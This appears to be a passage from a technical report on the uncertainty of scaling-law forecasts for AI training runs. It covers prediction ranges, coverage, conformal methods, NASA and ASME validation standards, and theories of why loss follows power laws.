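Varying the start date of a trend shows which choices matter, but not how likely the next system is to cross a threshold. To show that, the forecaster has to give a range with a probability attached, and the range can also be wrong. If a forecaster gives 95% ranges for many forecasts, about 95% of the ranges should contain the outcome. The *coverage* is the share that actually contain it.

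Poor coverage is an especially serious problem for Forecast C. Under the safety margin worked out earlier, a predicted score of about 66% left a 0.2% chance of crossing the 80% threshold, assuming the errors had a standard deviation of five points. If the true standard deviation is ten points, that chance is about 7.5%.

### Where forecast errors come from

Most published ranges come from a regression formula or from bootstrapping, and both leave out some of the main sources of error.

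| Source of error | Example | Do the usual ranges include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run noise | Two runs that differ only in their random starting values end at different losses | Yes in a range for the next run, no in a range for the fitted curve |
| Fitted constants | A different set of pilots gives a slightly different slope | Yes |
| Loss floor | Pilots far above the floor provide little information about its height | Only if the forecaster estimates the floor instead of fixing it |
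| Choice of equation | Two equations fit the pilots equally well and then diverge | No |
| Benchmark sampling | A different 500 questions of the same kind would give a different score | Only if the forecaster resamples the questions |
| Change of recipe | The planned run uses a new optimizer or a new mixture of text | No |

Bootstrapping resamples the training runs but fits the same equation each time, so the refits can agree closely and all be wrong. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) held out roughly the tenth of runs that used the most compute in each of nine datasets, then refitted several equations to 200 resampled versions of the rest. On small networks that classify handwritten digits, the basic scaling law typically missed the held-out losses by a factor of about 1.4, or 0.331 on a logarithmic scale. In 95% of the refits, this error was between 0.328 and 0.334. Many of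 these networks were trained repeatedly on the same few examples, and the basic law has no term for the harm caused by that repetition.

The choice of equation also affected accuracy on the original Chinchilla runs, where three equations had typical errors of 1.9%, 2.3% and 6.7%. A forecaster who bootstrapped only one of them would not have seen this difference.

Bryant and Liu add that a fit holds only for one network design, one kind of training data and one recipe. Hu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much error a change can add. Their logistic curves predicted benchmark scores for Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid, two sets of systems built differently from those in the fit, with about four times the error they had for new runs of familiar systems. Size may explain some of the increase, since the largest Pythia system has 12 billion parameters and the largest in the fit had 1 billion.

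The error from sampling benchmark questions is easier to calculate. If a system gets 60% on 500 questions, the 95% range for its score on all questions of that kind is about 56% to 64%. This error matters to a developer who treats the score as a measure of a wider ability, as in Forecast C, but not to one who wants to predict the score on those exact 500 questions.

Readers also have to check what a published interval covers. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a law's average error on held-out runs as 0.0116, with a 95% interval of 0.0092 to 0.0142. The interval comes from resampling the held-out runs 10,000 times without refitting the law, and the paper states that it excludes uncertainty from random seeds and fitting. It covers the average error on similar runs, not the next result. The 90% band that Zhao and Ren draw around an extrapolated curve also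 covers only the mean, so it leaves out the noise in a new run.

### A worked range from five runs

In an invented example of the usual calculation, a developer trains five systems, using 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations, and wants to predict the loss of a run with 10²⁵. The developer knows that the loss cannot fall below 1.8. The *excess loss*, the part above this floor, falls by about a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute, from 1.50 for the smallest run to 0.60 for the largest. Extending this trend gives an excess loss of 0.30 for the planned run, and so a loss of 2.10.

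The five points lie close to a straight line when the developer plots the natural logarithm of excess loss against the base-10 logarithm of compute. Their residual spread is 0.01, or about 1% of the excess loss. The 95% prediction range is the forecast plus or minus

$$t \, s \, \sqrt{1 + h}, \qquad h = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{(u_* - \bar{u})^2}{\sum_j (u_j - \bar{u})^2}$$

Here s is the residual spread, K is the number of runs, u is the logarithm of compute for each run, ū is its average and u* is its value for the planned run. The *leverage* h grows as the forecast moves away from the middle of the data. The 1 under the square root allows for noise in the new run. The multiplier t is 3.182, which is large because five runs provide little information about the size of the noise.

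The average of u is 20 and the squared distances from it sum to 10, so the leverage at 25 is 1/5 + 25/10 = 2.7. The range is therefore ±3.182 × 0.01 × √3.7, or about ±0.061. In terms of loss, it runs from 2.08 to 2.12.

A benchmark can turn this narrow range of losses into a wide range of scores. Suppose the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) change by 20 for each unit of log excess loss. Scores on this steep benchmark climb from 10% to 90% while excess loss falls by a fifth, and a central forecast of 50% has a range of roughly 23% to 77%. On the gentler benchmark invented in the first section, the same range of losses would give scores of about 57% to 63%.

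| Compute of the planned run | Leverage | 95% range in log excess loss | Range around a 50% score on the steep benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.6 | ±0.040 | 31% to 69% |
| 10²³ | 1.1 | ±0.046 | 28% to 72% |
| 10²⁵ | 2.7 | ±0.061 | 23% to 77% |

The range for a run a thousand times larger than the largest pilot run is only about 1.5 times as wide as the range at the edge of the data. The formula assumes the line stays straight, so it allows for error in the slope but not for a bend.

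More pilots narrow the range but do not test that assumption. If the developer trained five systems at each size and found the same spread, the range at 10²⁵ would shrink to ±0.026 and the range of scores would shrink to 37–63%. Both ranges would still depend on having the right equation and knowing the loss floor.

### Errors in individual runs

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues calculate how an error in one pilot run affects the forecast. When the fit is a straight line, the forecast is a weighted sum of the measurements, and runs farther from the middle of the ladder have weights of larger magnitude. The weights in the invented ladder, from smallest run to largest, are −0.8, −0.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. Their squares add up to 2.7, the leverage. If the largest run's excess loss is 1% too high, the forecast excess loss is 1.2% too high, while the same error in the smallest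 run makes the forecast 0.8% too low.

The negative weights matter because small systems are harder to tune, so their measured losses tend to be too high. Suppose poor tuning raises the excess loss by 5% in the smallest run and by 2% in the next. The forecast is then about 4.5% too low, an error nearly three-quarters the size of the 6% margin. Repeating the runs with the same poor settings would not reveal the mistake.

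Lourie and colleagues also estimate how much tuning would fix this. If two settings effectively determine the loss, the expected gap between the best result found and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to the number of random trials. With three settings, the gap shrinks more slowly, and a developer would need about 860 trials to match the result of 100 trials with two. These figures assume no random noise in the results. In their worked example, the developer should run the most trials at the smallest size, where each takes the least compute, but use the most compute at the largest, where errors have the most weight. They leave testing this plan to future work.

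### Errors in the loss floor

The weights are exact only if the forecaster knows the loss floor. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to independent samples of 128 runs, using systems of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed well near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimates of the floor varied widely.

The five-run example shows how easily a wrong floor can go unnoticed. Suppose the developer believes the floor is 1.6 when it is really 1.8. Even without noise, the logarithms no longer lie exactly on a straight line, but they are all within 0.008 of one. That is less than the ordinary noise of 0.01, so the developer has little reason to suspect an error. The forecast for 10²⁵ becomes 2.05, with a 95% range of 2.02 to 2.08, which does not include the true value of 2.10.

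The choice of floor can also change which of two designs is predicted to do better. Lourie and colleagues compared two network designs that differ in where they place normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network to a manageable size. The laws predicted that the design that did worse in their experiments would overtake the other at sizes beyond those tested if each design had its own floor, but never if the two shared one. Lourie and colleagues preferred the design that did better near the sizes they tested, where they considered the laws most reliable.

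A forecaster can include this error by estimating the floor along with the other constants, which usually gives a much wider range. The choice of equation requires a separate comparison. The basic law missed by an average of 5.17% on Meta's three largest runs. At a loss of 2.10, that would be about 0.11, six times the margin of 0.018 in the worked example.

### How often ranges contain the outcome

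Few researchers have checked the coverage of forecast ranges. *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, a 2026 workshop paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, tested intervals from ordinary regression in a simulation based loosely on Pythia. Beyond the range of compute used for the fit, the nominal 95% intervals had joint coverage of only 61.3%.

The shortfall may be smaller than it looks. Joint coverage is normally the share of cases in which every held-out result falls inside its interval. With ten independent results, each with a perfect 95% range, this would happen only about 60% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also call the intervals confidence intervals, which usually means ranges for the fitted line rather than for the next run. In the five-run example, that range would be ±0.052 instead of ±0.061.

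They attribute the poor coverage to assumptions that extrapolation violates, such as normally distributed errors and a correct equation. This is reasonable, since the regression formula gives the right coverage at any distance when its assumptions hold. But the results are simulated, so they can't show how large the shortfall would be on a real training ladder.

Hu and colleagues tested forecast ranges on real training runs. They trained a neural network on the histories of 144 runs to predict how benchmark scores would change during training. From the first 20% of a new run, including the losses on individual tokens, the network forecast a median and an 80% range for each later score on 66 tasks. The ranges contained 77.6% of the outcomes, compared with 74.6% for a version that used only earlier scores.

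Those are good results, but an overall figure can hide poor coverage where it matters most. For example, if ranges contain 85% of the outcomes for three-quarters of the forecasts and 55% for the rest, overall coverage is 77.5%. Hu and colleagues' tests mixed new runs of familiar systems with larger systems and a new network design, so coverage could have been much lower for the harder forecasts than for the easier ones. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating their upper boundary's coverage separately for each band of compute and recording whether it is too high or too low. The highest band is the relevant one for a forecast about the next frontier system.

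Hu and colleagues' method also needs the first fifth of the run, so it can't provide a range before training begins. It would suit the developer in Forecast B later, when the developer tests partly trained versions and revises its list of dangerous-capability tests.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 95% ranges for published systems' scores on two public leaderboards. Nearly all the ranges contained the observed scores, and most were narrow. The exceptions included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The paper attributes most of the ranges' width to differences between systems that its equation can't predict, and less to uncertainty in the fitted constants, so adding more systems to the fit would not narrow them much. These results are encouraging for predicting scores on the same kinds of benchmark, but they would support Forecast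 C only if the ranges also held for systems both newer and larger than those in the fit.

Coverage also takes many forecasts to measure. Suppose a forecaster's 95% ranges contain only 80% of outcomes. One correct forecast would be weak evidence that the ranges are accurate, because it would happen 80% of the time. Even after 20 independent forecasts, there would be a 41% chance of three misses or fewer, a result that accurate 95% ranges could easily produce. Developers train too few large systems to run such a test on their own. Very wide ranges, like METR's for time horizons, pass the test easily, so forecasters should also report their width.

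### Conformal ranges

*Conformal prediction* builds a range from past errors without assuming they follow a normal distribution. The forecaster fits an equation to some runs, uses it to predict others left out of the fit, called calibration runs, and sorts the errors by size. With nine calibration runs, the largest error gives the margin for a 90% range.

If the new run is interchangeable with the nine calibration runs, a condition statisticians call *exchangeability*, its error is equally likely to have any of the ten possible ranks. It will be the largest only one time in ten. The method can use any equation, even a poor one, because larger calibration errors produce a wider range.

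An 80% range needs at least four calibration runs, and a 95% range needs at least 19. A single earlier run supports only a 50% range.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this method to scaling laws, measuring each error relative to the size of the loss. Their 90% ranges had 89.7% joint coverage on simulated data. They prove that the ranges have the right coverage on average without assuming a particular error distribution. That kind of guarantee still requires exchangeability, which forecasting a much larger run is likely to violate.

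A developer knows in advance that the planned run is the largest, and errors often grow with the distance extrapolated. Suppose the nine calibration errors are 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.7%, 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.2%, so the 90% range is ±1.2%. If errors are three times as large at the scale of the planned run, only the three smallest would still fall within that range, and coverage would be about a third instead of 90%.

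On Marin's Delphi ladder, a conformal range built from the errors on all six smaller runs would also have missed the largest run. The best method in *Meta Models* had average errors of 0.005 and 0.006 at the two smaller test sizes, so no single error among those six runs can have been much larger than 0.018. Its error on the largest run was 0.032.

The developer can reduce the problem by calibrating on extrapolations as long as the one it plans to make. To prepare for a thousandfold extrapolation, it could fit a law to runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations, predict a run with 10²², and repeat this with other sets of runs. This makes exchangeability more plausible, but the developer still has to assume that extrapolations from small runs go wrong in the same way as those from large runs. Nine earlier full-size systems, each with a forecast made before training, would be better evidence, though even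 those would not help much if the new system used a very different recipe.

Hu and colleagues suggest combining their ranges with conformal methods. Bryant and Liu saw the need for a conformal approach after their own equation did worse than a rival in two of 18 extrapolation tests, and they describe one. Both proposals are useful within a stable range of conditions, but forecasters still have to argue that the next run resembles the earlier ones.

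Ranges may also be narrow because forecasters try many equations and report the one that looks best. Saks (2026), in *The Validation Crisis*, an unreviewed book by a single author, tries to correct forecasts of human-level AI for this with a method from finance. The method assumes independent data from a process that doesn't change over time, and Saks acknowledges that AI progress does not meet this condition. It also requires the number of alternatives the forecaster tried, which he acknowledges is rarely disclosed. He predicted that the correction would widen one forecast's range by a factor of at least 2.3, but the actual factor was 1.285. The concern about trying many equations is sound, but his corrected ranges are not reliable enough to use here.

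### Uncertainty levels for Forecasts A, B and C

NASA accepts uncertainty described in words when little information is available, but a forecast needs numbers to get above level 1. NASA did not assign these grades.

| Forecast | Level | Main obstacle to a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| A: loss of the next run | 2, or 3 with more work | Including the choice of equation and small changes of recipe |
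| B: benchmark score of the same run | 2 | No estimate of the effect of further training |
| C: next frontier system stays below a danger threshold | 1 | No numbers for most of the important sources |

For Forecast A to earn level 2, the developer must repeat some runs to measure noise, estimate the floor along with the other constants, and compare several equations. The developer must also label noise as variation and doubts about the floor or equation as ignorance, then carry both through to a range for the loss. A regression range with a fixed floor and a single equation would fall short because it omits too many sources of uncertainty. To reach level 3, the developer would have to carry every known source through to the result, including any differences between the recipes of the pilots and the planned run. Level 4 also requires the developer to validate the method for combining the errors,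 but there are too few large runs to check its coverage.

Forecast B can reach level 2 if the developer carries the range for the loss through the S-curve and adds the uncertainty in the curve itself. If the score stands for a wider ability, the developer also has to add the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The forecast can't reach level 3 while the developer knows that further training will change the score but has no estimate of how much.

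The range may also be too wide to be useful. A forecast of 23% to 77% gives a developer little help in deciding which tests to prepare. Before fitting anything, the developer could set an acceptance criterion for uncertainty, such as a range no wider than ten points either way.

Forecast C earns level 1 if the forecaster lists its sources of uncertainty in words. A regression range around the trend covers only the scatter of past scores and uncertainty in its slope. The forecaster would also need numbers for the effect of new training methods, for differences in how companies test their systems, and for how closely the benchmark tracks the dangerous ability. Until most of those numbers exist, a 95% range doesn't raise the grade, and the developer should not use it to set a safety margin.

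## Theory and the use of forecasts outside the tested range

Nearly all the ranges in the last section assume that the fitted equation still holds at the size of the planned run. Earlier runs can't confirm this, because a forecast about a system larger than any yet trained lies outside the domain of validation. Both standards allow such forecasts but call for the forecaster to justify them.

### NASA's limits and warnings

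NASA defines two regions of inputs besides the domain of validation. The domain of verification contains the inputs for which the program gives a correct and sufficiently precise solution. The model's limits are the widest bounds, and the model stops working properly beyond them. Users may extrapolate past both domains but must stay within the limits.

These regions suit a simulation of airflow, which can fail numerically under extreme conditions, but a scaling law almost never fails this way. Anyone can put 10³⁰ operations into the formula and get an arithmetically correct answer, so the domain of verification covers practically every size. Level 3 of the use assessment requires a use within that domain, and a scaling law always meets this condition. The grade therefore depends on whether the use differs only in minor ways from earlier ones, which is the other condition. A forecaster should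 also write down limits that the formula does not include, such as the condition that the recipe stays the same.

If a use goes beyond either domain, NASA requires a warning that states the limit, how far the use exceeds it, and the consequences for the results. Suppose the largest run a developer has predicted correctly used 10²² operations and the next will use 10²⁴. The warning would state that the planned run exceeds the tested compute by a factor of 100, that nobody knows whether the curve keeps its slope over that range, and how far the loss could be from the forecast if it doesn't. For Forecast C, the warning belongs in the safety case, next to the claim that the system will stay below the threshold.

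### Applicability under the ASME standard

In *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models* (2017), Pathmanathan and colleagues noted that biomedical modellers often can't validate a model in a setting close to its intended use, for ethical, technical or financial reasons. They proposed splitting the broad question of applicability, which ASME covers with two factors, into narrower questions that the modeller answers with evidence and expert judgment. For the three forecasts, the questions might be these:

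| Question | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the predicted number the one that matters? | Yes, if it covers the splits of compute being compared | Partly, since further training will change the score | Only if the benchmark tracks the dangerous ability |
| How much larger is the new system? | Known | Known | Unknown if a competitor is building it |
| What has changed in the recipe? | Known | Known, but the pilots lack the further training | Often undisclosed |
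| What evidence would bridge the gap? | Forecasts of earlier large runs | Forecasts of earlier finished systems | Tests of the ability itself on earlier frontier systems |

More careful work can shrink most of these gaps, but not the gap in size.

### How engineers justify extrapolation

Engineers routinely extrapolate beyond their tests. NASA's handbook accepts that exploration and research projects often need models of systems that operate outside the domain of validation. Its example of a level 4 validation is a program that predicts the power from the International Space Station's solar arrays as other parts of the station shade them. NASA compared the predictions with video and telemetry from orbit, which nobody could have done before the station flew. If extrapolation alone disqualified a model, NASA couldn't use one to design the first spacecraft of its kind, when it has the least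 other evidence.

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem, since they can't cut off a working reactor's cooling as a test. They reproduce the loss of cooling in smaller test rigs and apply the results to the full plant. ASME's standard VVUQ 30.1 covers these scaling methods, which rely on *similarity*. Engineers rewrite the equations for the flow of heat and fluid in terms of dimensionless numbers, which are ratios whose units cancel. If the rig and the plant have the same shape and the same values of the numbers that matter, the equations imply that both behave in the same way.

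One such number is the Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's momentum with its internal friction:

$$Re = \frac{vL}{\nu}$$

v is the speed of the fluid, L is the width of the pipe and ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. For cold water moving at 2 metres per second through a pipe 1 metre wide, Re is about 2 million. A rig a tenth as wide reaches the same value at 20 metres per second, or at about 6 if the water is close to boiling, because hot water is less viscous. Although the rig is much smaller than the plant, the engineer isn't extrapolating in the variable that governs the flow. Rigs can seldom match every relevant number, so engineers also have to decide which effects matter most and estimate the error from the rest.

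An engineer can also use the Reynolds number to predict where a fitted curve will stop working. In a pipe 1 centimetre wide, water flows smoothly up to a Reynolds number of about 2,300, or 0.23 metres per second, and the pressure loss rises in proportion to the speed. Tests in this range give a nearly perfect straight line. At 2.3 metres per second the flow is turbulent, and the line predicts only about a ninth of the true pressure loss. An engineer who calculates the Reynolds number will expect the line to fail there, even though nothing in the slow tests shows it.

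In a similar example from NASA's handbook, engineers can often treat air as a "perfect gas" at low speeds, but this assumption can fail at the high temperatures of planetary entry. The handbook therefore recommends restricting the model to lower speeds and recording the reason. It also advises that a model's fidelity to the underlying physics becomes more important outside the domain of validation. These precedents support extrapolation by people who understand the mechanism well enough to know what might change.

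### Candidates for a similar number in AI

The closest thing to a dimensionless number in a training ladder is the ratio of tokens to parameters. A ladder that keeps this ratio fixed is a little like a set of rigs with the same shape. But loss still falls as models get larger at a fixed ratio, so matching the ratio doesn't make a pilot equivalent to the planned run. In the pipe example, the ladder corresponds to a series of tests at rising Reynolds numbers, all of them below the plant's.

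Loss itself is another candidate, because a forecaster could ignore systems' sizes and recipes if any two systems with the same loss had the same abilities. That assumption holds tolerably well for some benchmarks within one recipe but fails across recipes, as the comparison of systems trained on C4 and RedPajama showed. The forecaster would also still have to extrapolate, because the planned run should reach a lower loss than any pilot.

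A theory of why loss follows a power law could still help if it specified the conditions under which the law holds. Researchers have developed two main explanations.

### The data-manifold account

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the idea that real data vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but most settings of those pixels don't look like a face. Photographs of faces lie close to a surface, or *manifold*, within the space of all possible images. The number of independent directions along the surface is its *intrinsic dimension*, d.

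The account assumes that a network in effect divides the surface into small regions and fits a simple function in each. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, and therefore about 2^d times as many parameters. If the fit in each region is a straight line, its error shrinks with the square of the width. The excess loss is roughly the square of that error, so it shrinks with the fourth power of the width. Together, these steps give

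$$L - E \propto N^{-4/d}$$

With an intrinsic dimension of 12, the exponent is 1/3, as in the invented ladder from the first section.

Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, applied the same reasoning to the amount of data and called this regime *resolution-limited*. They also described a *variance-limited* regime, in which a network is already wide enough, or has enough data, that adding more only reduces random fluctuations. The exponent is then 1 regardless of the data. Parameters and data can each be in either regime, giving four combinations.

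Researchers can test the account by measuring d separately from the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan did this by training "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks whose properties they could adjust, and they report that the results confirmed the theory. They also tested it on image classifiers and GPT-type language models.

Other researchers have used the theory in reverse, starting from measured exponents and inferring the dimension. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports exponents of about 1 for parameters and 0.54 for data in MIST, a family of AI systems for chemistry. It interprets the parameter exponent as a sign of the variance-limited regime and infers a low intrinsic dimension from the data exponent. (With a numerator of 4, the dimension would be about 7.) This may be a useful diagnosis, but it doesn't test the theory, since almost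 any measured exponent would have implied some dimension.

In 2026, Zhao and Ren set out the assumptions in more detail. The data must lie on a smooth, bounded surface, the regions must be of similar size and shape, and the function being learned must be smooth to a known degree. The resulting upper bound on the error applies only if the network can fit the function this way. Deep networks that adapt their regions can follow a different rate. The exponent also depends on how efficiently the network reuses its parameters.

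Their version does predict how one design change should alter the exponent. Turning or moving a molecule in space doesn't change its properties, so a network built to ignore position and orientation has six fewer dimensions to learn. If this lowers d from 18 to 12, the exponent for the approximation error rises by 50%. A forecaster could register a prediction like this before training either network.

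### The quanta account

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose instead that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call *quanta*. A network learns the most frequently used pieces first. Suppose the piece with rank k is useful in a share of the text proportional to k^−(1+α), and each missing piece raises the loss in proportion to that share. A network that has learned the first n pieces then has an excess loss of

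$$L - E \propto \sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^{1+\alpha}} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If the number of pieces a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, the loss follows a power law in N with exponent α. The total loss falls smoothly, even though the network may learn each piece suddenly, because it is summed over thousands of pieces.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. For language systems, they used gradients (the signals that adjust a network in training) to automatically sort behaviour into skills. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow a power law that matches the measured exponent.

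The account also links the exponents for parameters and data. A piece that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as much text to encounter, which gives a data exponent of α/(1+α), where α is the parameter exponent. With the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for parameters, the data exponent should be 0.25, not far from their 0.28. But the refitted exponents are 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, while under the theory the data exponent must be smaller than the parameter exponent. The refitted values are uncertain, so this mismatch is a warning sign but doesn't refute the theory.

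*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem. The quanta model predicts the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper proposes a Domino model, in which a network learns skills one after another and the two exponents are equal. Equal exponents seem closer to published results. However, the Domino model predicts no improvement with size when a skill's frequency is exactly inversely proportional to its rank. The paper uses a third model for that case and doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling. If forecasters can choose among the three models after seeing the exponents, the model they choose tells them little about the next run.

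### Whether the theories set a range

Zhao and Ren describe the power law as the middle part of a longer curve. With very little data, a system can do no better than its best guess. With more data, the error falls as a power law until it levels off at the floor. They conclude that an exponent describes the measured family of systems over the interval used to fit it.

Under the quanta account, this interval could end abruptly. Suppose that in the invented ladder the useful pieces run out at 8 billion parameters. The pilots' losses could be the same, because the fitted floor would account for the difference. For a run with 64 billion parameters and eight times as many tokens as the 8-billion-parameter run, the equation would predict a loss of 1.95. The actual loss would be 2.025, because there would be no useful pieces left for the extra parameters to represent.

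To find the end of the range in advance, a forecaster would need to know how many pieces there are. Under the manifold account, they would need to know that the data have the same intrinsic dimension at finer scales than any pilot has resolved. Neither theory provides this information, so a forecaster can't use either one to find the limit for a training run in the way an engineer uses the Reynolds number to predict whether flow in a pipe will be turbulent.

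The theories are even less informative about particular abilities. The manifold account deals only with total error. The quanta account at least implies an order in which skills are learned. With α at 0.34, a skill used a tenth as often as another has a rank about 5.6 times higher, and so needs a network with 5.6 times as many parameters. To apply this to a danger threshold, a developer would have to know which skills an ability such as hacking requires and how often each appears in the training text. Michaud and colleagues identified skills by examining systems that were already trained, which is too late for a forecast.

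In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) make a related criticism. They distinguish a weak hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law of compute, from a strong one, that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. The weak hypothesis would be falsified if the loss stopped falling, but the strong one is unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. They consider the weak hypothesis uninteresting on its own, which is too harsh for Forecast A, where the developer wants to know the loss. Their criticism applies differently to Forecast C, which predicts that a named system will stay below a named threshold. That forecast can be wrong, but no theory of scaling gives a reason to expect it to be right.

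### Broken scaling laws

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) describes curves made of several power laws joined by smooth bends, or "breaks". With one break, the equation for excess loss can be written as

$$L - E = b\,C^{-c}\left(1 + \left(\frac{C}{C_1}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-\delta f}$$

The bracket is almost exactly 1 well below the break at C₁, so the curve there is an ordinary power law with exponent c. The exponent changes to c + δ well above the break, and the constant f sets how gradual the bend is.

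If the break is at 10²² operations and δ is 0.1, the excess loss at 10²³ operations is about 21% lower than the original power law predicts. At 10²¹, a sharp bend (f = 0.1) changes the excess loss by about one part in a trillion, which no experiment could detect. A gradual bend (f = 1) changes it by about 1%, no more than the noise in the five-run example. A developer whose largest pilot used 10²¹ operations would see a good fit in both cases.

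In one of the paper's experiments, small networks learned to add four-digit numbers. The curve became steeper at about 415 training examples, but the researchers could extrapolate it accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720. Even when they simulated the same curve without noise, to imitate an unlimited number of repeated runs, they needed points up to about 415. So when a break is sharp enough, an accurate forecast needs a run near the break, however many smaller runs it includes.

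In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extended the equation to cover parameters, data, training steps and other settings together. The extended equation extrapolated to held-out results better than the alternatives they tried for 89% of language tasks and 61% of image tasks. On the original Chinchilla data, its typical error in loss was 0.4%, against 1.7% for the basic scaling law. The extra flexibility helps when the data contain signs of a bend.

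It doesn't remove the limit. Caballero and colleagues also studied a small network learning a logical puzzle, on which it makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. Their equation extrapolated the eventual improvement, but only when some of the fitted points were close enough to the break. Each point was also an average of more than 100 runs, and a developer could never afford that many runs of a large system.

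### Limiting forecasts to short steps

A developer could reply that it doesn't need to forecast very far. It could predict the capabilities of a system slightly larger than the last one, train and test that system, add the result to the evidence, and repeat the process. NASA's handbook supports the principle that a modeller can justifiably extend the domain of validation if a prediction beyond the existing data later proves correct.

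How short the steps need to be depends on how sharply the curve might bend. In the worst case, a sharp break comes immediately after the last tested system and raises the exponent by δ. A run s times larger then has an excess loss s^−δ times the forecast. To keep the error below a fraction e, the step must satisfy

$$s \le (1-e)^{-1/\delta}$$

| Change in exponent (δ) | Largest step for a 5% error in excess loss | Largest step for a 10% error |
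|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8-fold | 8.2-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.7-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |

The acceptable error depends on the decision. For an excess loss of 0.30, a 5% error is 0.015 in loss, which hardly matters for a budget. On the steep invented benchmark, the same error would move a predicted score from 50% to 74%. A developer could estimate δ from the largest bends in earlier ladders, but no theory rules out a larger bend. A single ability can change much more abruptly than total loss.

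Short steps can also leave too little time to prepare precautions. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. If better security takes a year to build, a forecast has to reach at least nine times the effective scale of the latest tested system, which is farther than any step in the table. The developer can solve this by slowing down or by preparing the precautions before it knows whether it needs them.

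The developer also has to test each new system for the quantity the next decision depends on. A correct prediction of loss extends the tested range for loss but not for hacking ability. One new system provides only what NASA's handbook calls "point validation", agreement at a single set of inputs, which might be luck. A new recipe further weakens the case for relying on the forecast. NASA requires developers of a model to record *obsolescence criteria*, meaning changes to the real system that would invalidate the model. For a scaling law, these would include a new network design or a new method of further training.

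The argument is therefore strongest for Forecast A, because the developer controls the size of the step and can hold the recipe nearly fixed. It is much weaker for Forecast C when another company is building the next frontier system. That company chooses the step, may also change the recipe, and has no reason to keep either within the range that someone else's forecast can support.

### Levels for Forecasts A, B and C

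NASA did not assign these levels. Conceptual validation is the condition for level 1 of the validation factor.

| Forecast | Conceptual validation | Use assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A: loss of the next run | Met | 2, or 3 for a short step with nearly the same recipe |
| B: benchmark score of the same run | Met for the score before further training | 1, or 2 if the pilots had the same further training |
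| C: next frontier system stays below a danger threshold | Met only if the forecaster can defend its assumptions about methods and the benchmark | 0, or 1 on the same condition |

Forecast A meets the condition for conceptual validation on the lenient reading described earlier. The theories make that reading more reasonable by offering plausible mechanisms for a power law, but a grader who wanted a settled explanation wouldn't find them sufficient. The forecast gets level 2 for use on the assumption that the developer has already forecast some of its earlier large systems in the same way; a first forecast would get level 1.

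Forecast B reaches level 1 for use because it can still serve as a rough guide to which tests to prepare. Level 2 also requires earlier forecasts of finished systems, so that the new use differs only moderately from previous ones.

Even level 1 for use requires that the assumptions and outputs suit the decision. Unless the forecaster can show that the benchmark tracks the dangerous ability and that training methods will keep improving at their past rate, the evidence for Forecast C is insufficient. Under NASA's procedure, the project must then either reject the use or allow it with restrictions and a warning to the decision-maker.
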